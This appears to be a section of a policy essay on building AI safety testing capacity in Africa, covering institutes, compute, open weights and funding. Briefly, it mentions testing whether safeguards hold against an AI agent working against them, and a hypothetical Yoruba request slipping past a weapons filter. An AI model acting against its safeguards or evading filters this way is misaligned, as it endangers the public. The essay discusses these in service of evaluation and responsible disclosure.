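In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study AI's risks on the continent and secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Few African governments had started such work. A survey they cite, with data up to November 2023, found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had such activity in all three of government policy, government action and the work of outside groups.

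The nearest thing to such an institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched it on 28 September 2025, according to the university's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). Britain and Canada fund it through AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that supports 12 AI laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa. *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, from IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds the programme, describes the Hub as the first of the 12 to specialise in policy and governance. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* promises open-access research, tools for detecting risks in several African languages, and training for students and policymakers. Neither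 announcement gives a budget for the Hub.

The Hub has already contributed to the debate about catastrophe, since five of the nine researchers who wrote Ireri and colleagues' case for African safety evaluations belong to it. But it is a university centre that is not a member of the international network and cannot require developers to share their models. To do the work of a state institute, it would need agreements with developers and more people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities. An average institute costs about $10 million a year, but training people costs much less. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal for a programme in Cape Town, puts the cost at around $20,500 per fellow, so 15 fellows would cost about $300,000.

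An African institute would do most to prevent catastrophe by testing what other institutes test badly, such as how an agent manages a clinic's supplies during a power failure, or whether a filter recognises a weapons request in Somali. Repeating the British institute's biology tests would add little. An African institute would also give ministers evidence from people who answer to them, which the ministers could use to decide whether to allow a model in their hospitals.

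The Hub's independence is harder to believe in while Britain and Canada fund it. Foreign funding doesn't show that the Hub serves foreign interests, and its researchers have criticised tests designed in the West. Still, a funder that can end a grant has influence even if it never does so. If the African Union paid even a modest share, the Hub could survive a change in British or Canadian priorities.

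### Cheaper tests and shared findings

Researchers can improve testing before anyone founds an institute. Ireri and colleagues recommend Inspect, a British software tool for testing AI, and Control Arena, which tests whether safeguards hold when an AI agent works against them. A researcher could set the agent's task in a country with scarce resources and leave the rest of the test almost unchanged.

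They also recommend quantisation, which stores each number in a model less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They estimate that equipment for running a mid-size open model costs between $4,500 and $9,000. They want frontier developers to offer African researchers computing grants, access to models and technical mentoring. They also want researchers to share their methods and findings so that others can build on them.

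Cheap testing methods have drawbacks. A compressed model may behave differently from the one people use, so when a test gives an alarming result, testers should repeat it on the original model. Ireri and colleagues suggest that frontier models could write test scenarios where local data is scarce, but a model that misunderstands Hausa may write misleading tests in Hausa. Collecting real data takes longer, and Ireri and colleagues admit the results may arrive too late to influence a release.

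Findings also need careful handling. If a researcher discovers that a request in Yoruba gets past a safeguard against weapons advice, publishing the finding immediately would help anyone who wants that advice. She should tell the developer first and publish after the fix, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Developers would have to respond promptly, or researchers would have little reason to wait.

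Segun and colleagues want tests for at least 25 African languages and an early warning system that looks for deepfakes and incitement on social media, messaging services and radio. A warning that reached local peacebuilders in time could prevent killings, but a government could use the same system to find its critics. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and they cite the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts. A safer version would scan only public material and send warnings to journalists and civil society groups as well as officials.

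### Pay and health standards for data work

Critics often demand better treatment for data workers, but they seldom ask developers to put it in a safety framework. Before the United Nations' Geneva meeting in July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance asked for a global minimum standard for "meaningful and dignified work" (full text in CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). In a separate submission, *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Alliance asks for strong labour protections as AI changes the economy. Both demands are much broader than the terms of a labelling contract.

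A developer could still write specific standards into its framework. It could set a minimum wage for workers at every supplier, limit how much graphic material a person reads in a day, pay for counselling, and let workers move to other tasks without losing money. It would also have to name its suppliers, and an outside auditor would have to speak to workers without their managers present.

Developers could afford the higher wages. OpenAI's project in Kenya employed about three dozen labellers, most of whom earned roughly $240 a month. Tripling their pay would have added about $207,000 a year. Raising pay at every supplier of a large developer would cost far more, but a standard that covered only a few suppliers would encourage the developer to move work to the others.

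This reform would probably do little to prevent catastrophe. Its main justification is fairness to the people who bear the burden of a safeguard. The auditor should therefore report on labour and dangerous capabilities separately, so that a company can't make up for weak biological safeguards by paying its labellers well.

### Guaranteed access for defenders

Defenders in poorer countries can now apply for Anthropic's restricted cyber models, but they have no guarantee of access. A guarantee could reserve access for teams that protect hospitals, banks and public services in these countries, much as the flu contracts reserve vaccine. Tuhu Nugraha's call for limited testing partnerships is a modest version of this idea. Segun and colleagues propose an annual African Union forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, that would bargain with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member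 states. Such a forum could negotiate guaranteed access.

Giving every ministry a login to the restricted model would create many accounts for criminals to steal. Instead, a regional emergency team could accept programs from ministries, scan them with the model and send back fixes. The model's developer could monitor one team closely, and the ministries would never use the model themselves. Several African countries already have computer emergency teams that could do part of this work. Ministries would still need staff to check and install the fixes.

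This would prevent some attacks without releasing the model to the public. It would also share protection more fairly, since a small country would no longer have to show that an attack on it could affect 100 million people. It would do less to give African governments a right to decide. A contract could stop Anthropic from cancelling access for commercial reasons, but not from obeying a US government order, so guaranteeing access would also require that government's agreement.

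### Shared computing

Segun and colleagues say a lack of computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. The most concrete attempt to correct this is a planned cluster at the University of Cape Town for researchers across the continent. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* puts the funding at C$8.4 million (about US$6 million) over 36 months. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) says the cluster will help African researchers develop, train and test AI systems.

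The cluster was still in early design in May 2026, when the project held its first workshop. Thwani (2026) reports in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* that participants considered storage, technical support and maintenance central to the project. The systems administrator Rob Simmonds warned that a cluster loses the most value in its first 18 months (half the length of the grant), so getting a reliable system running quickly matters more than maximum performance.

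A survey by the Science for Africa Foundation (2026) also found that hardware was only one constraint. Electricity, internet connections, purchasing, funding and skills held back the 67 African research institutions whose responses it used. Their readiness for scientific computing averaged 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Participants at the workshop also discussed what a fair allocation would be. The statistician Georgina Rakotonirainy pointed out that giving researchers equal shares can conflict with giving them equal waiting times, or with favouring under-represented groups. Safety testing can also be urgent. If a dangerous flaw appears in a model that African banks use, testers shouldn't have to wait for a month of weather forecasts to finish. A small reserve for emergencies would prevent that delay.

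Even with this computing power, testers would need developers' permission to examine closed models thoroughly, because those models run on the developers' machines. The cluster would mainly help with open models, automatic graders and experiments in African languages. It is far too small to train a frontier model, so it adds very little danger.

The July statement proposes a much larger project, a global public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory run jointly by its member states. A central hub would coordinate research centres and give people in poorer countries access. The facility could serve both justice and safety if it tested models and built specialised tools. But if it trained frontier models, it would become another developer with dangerous capabilities to protect, though one accountable to many governments.

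### Data sovereignty and national models

Data sovereignty is the idea that a country or community should control how others use data about it. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warns of countries depending on foreign AI trained on their own data. In its submission to the United Nations, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposes social licensing, which would require companies to get collective permission to use data, and stewardship of data by the communities concerned. Te Hiku Media practises such stewardship by controlling its Māori recordings.

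Letting communities license or withhold their data could give them a real say over its use and perhaps a share of the profits. It would hardly affect catastrophic risk, because a frontier developer can train a model in biology without recordings of Māori radio. It could also weaken safeguards. If speakers of a language withhold their recordings, developers have less material for teaching a filter to recognise dangerous requests in that language. A community could reduce this problem by licensing its data for safety tests while refusing commercial use.

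Who holds the rights also matters. If a law gives control to the state, a government that wants to watch its opponents may gain more from data sovereignty than those opponents do. The demands in the July statement partly avoid this danger because they include community rights and strong personal data protection as well as national sovereignty.

Some governments also want national AI models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises poorer countries against building trillion-dollar general-purpose models, but adds that importing foreign tools isn't enough and that countries should adapt AI to their languages and institutions. Adapting a model costs much less than building one, and adjusting it to answer in Hausa doesn't normally give it new abilities in biology or hacking.

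According to the Financial Express article *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, the Bank also recommends using several suppliers instead of seeking complete "AI sovereignty". A hospital that could switch models would have worried much less about the June shutdown of Anthropic's products. But if its second supplier is also American, one government can still cut off both, so the hospital might want a backup from another country or one that runs on its own machines.

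A national frontier programme would be more independent, but it would need its own security, testing and emergency procedures. Each additional programme gives thieves another place to steal a dangerous model and makes a race to release models harder to slow. India might manage these risks well, but a government that started a programme for prestige and then cut the programme's security budget would endanger neighbouring countries as well as its own.

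### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission, adapt it and keep using it after a foreign government objects. *Bridging digital gap to be decisive factor in global AI competition*, an opinion article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls cheap Chinese models the most practical way for developing economies to start using AI. China has an interest in promoting this view, since its companies publish many of these models.

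Open weights help testers as well. The network's Singapore-led language exercise used two open models, and a researcher in Cape Town can test such a model for months without asking the developer. But open weights don't remove every form of dependence, because even open models often run on infrastructure that a few corporations control, according to the July statement.

For the most capable models, open release conflicts with containment. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Methods that let a clinic run a model cheaply also help a criminal gang. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, the clinic's patients are at risk along with everyone else.

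Developers could reduce this conflict by testing a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, and keeping it closed if it crosses a threshold. Poorer countries would still get open models for translation, teaching and most office work. They would lose the most in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same abilities as attackers, so the compromise would work better if they were also guaranteed access to the closed models. It would fail if another developer published an equally dangerous model, so the threshold would have to bind both Chinese and American companies.

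### Is concentrated control the greater danger?

Critics can answer that containment protects the world from criminals by leaving a few companies and governments with enormous power. Someone who controlled the best AI could automate surveillance, propaganda and perhaps weapons, and hold on to power with little help from others. That would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, even if it killed too few people to meet the thresholds in the frontier laws.

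Poorer countries have particular reason to worry about this. In 1954, the United States backed a coup in Guatemala after a land reform threatened the holdings of the American company United Fruit. More recently, the Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents, which Huawei denied. A company's safeguards may also protect its own country's citizens more than foreigners. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but it didn't insist on the same protection for people elsewhere.

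Concentration is a real danger, but that doesn't mean more organisations should have dangerous models. Suppose that each organisation with such a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe through malice, carelessness or theft, independently of the others. With three organisations, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 3% a year. With 30, it is about 26%. Open release could give thousands of organisations access to the model.

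The danger that one organisation will dominate the rest probably falls fastest when the first few rivals appear. Going from one organisation to three may reduce it much more than going from 30 to 60. If both assumptions are right, the safest number is small but greater than one. However, three American companies that obey the same government may count as only one.

The critics can also reply that powerful rivals may restrain each other and still dominate everyone else. Soviet power didn't protect Guatemala from the United States, for example, and Malawi could be at the mercy of American and Chinese companies even if neither country could defeat the other. But open weights wouldn't reliably protect Malawians either. A security service that wanted to read everyone's messages could run a downloaded model on its own servers, where no company could refuse the request, and it would have far more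 data and computers than the opposition.

Control over a model can be shared without distributing copies of it. Evaluators from several countries could examine the same closed model and have the right to publish what they found. A developer could refuse to help any government persecute its opponents, whatever their nationality, and let outsiders check whether it kept that promise. Such checks would reduce the power of those who control frontier AI without giving criminals another copy. But they depend on the consent of companies and governments that would lose power by agreeing. Many critics find open weights more attractive for this reason, since nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

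### Who would pay?

Poorer governments have little money for any of this. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points to their high public debt and says they often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI. The World Bank warns that if each country builds its own chips, data centres and models, they all lose economies of scale and spend money on duplicate systems instead of health and education.

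Attracting foreign companies can be expensive too. The World Bank describes incentives such as a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. It warns that countries may undercut one another, leaving the public with much of the risk while companies take much of the profit.

The budget objection is decisive against a Malawian frontier model, but much weaker against a regional testing institute. If all 55 members of the African Union equally shared a budget of $10 million a year, each would pay about $180,000. If a nurse costs $5,000 a year, the same money would pay for 36 nurses in each country, and a health minister could reasonably prefer them.

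However, the rest of the world would also benefit if an African institute found a dangerous flaw, so there is a good case for rich countries and developers to pay most of the cost. The July statement applies the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI infrastructure and models in poorer countries. Under this principle, which comes from climate negotiations, all countries share a duty, but those with more means and more responsibility for the problem do more. The principle fits safety testing at least as well, because the developers who would pay are also creating the danger.

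### Is reform from within enough?

The two coalitions behind the July statement want much more than better tests. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) gives their membership as 45 and 26 civil society organisations. They say that American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, that the emerging order "lacks legitimacy", and that the many AI governance summits have failed to address corporate impunity and extraction. On this view, an African institute could examine models very competently while the same companies kept their profits and power.

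The critics ask for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. They also want governments to adopt a proposed UN treaty that would hold multinational companies responsible for abuses in their supply chains. The treaty could do more for data workers than a company's voluntary framework, because workers might be able to enforce it in court.

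Their proposals are less developed on catastrophe. The moratorium covers autonomous weapons and spyware, but the statement doesn't mention models that help people make pathogens or specify who should test for such abilities. It does ask developers to follow the precautionary principle, which roughly means restraint when an activity might cause grave harm, even without proof that it will. Applied to frontier AI, this would favour a slowdown and strict limits on the most dangerous models. The coalitions also want global funding for locally led models and public computing power, which could spread dangerous capabilities unless the same principle governed those projects. They could consistently ask for both precaution and funding, but they would have to accept limits on publicly owned AI as well as on OpenAI's.

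The critics are right that the modest reforms would barely change ownership. Neither an African institute nor a guaranteed licence would let an African government stop an American company from releasing a model. But the British institute can't stop a release either, and it still finds flaws that developers fix. Waiting for a treaty would leave such flaws in place for years. If companies used an African institute to claim African consent to their releases, its staff could refuse to endorse a decision they had no part in and publish their findings anyway.

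The coalitions themselves still seek reform from within. After the Geneva meeting, they joined three other civil society coalitions in writing the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which recommends ways to make the next UN dialogues more inclusive and effective.
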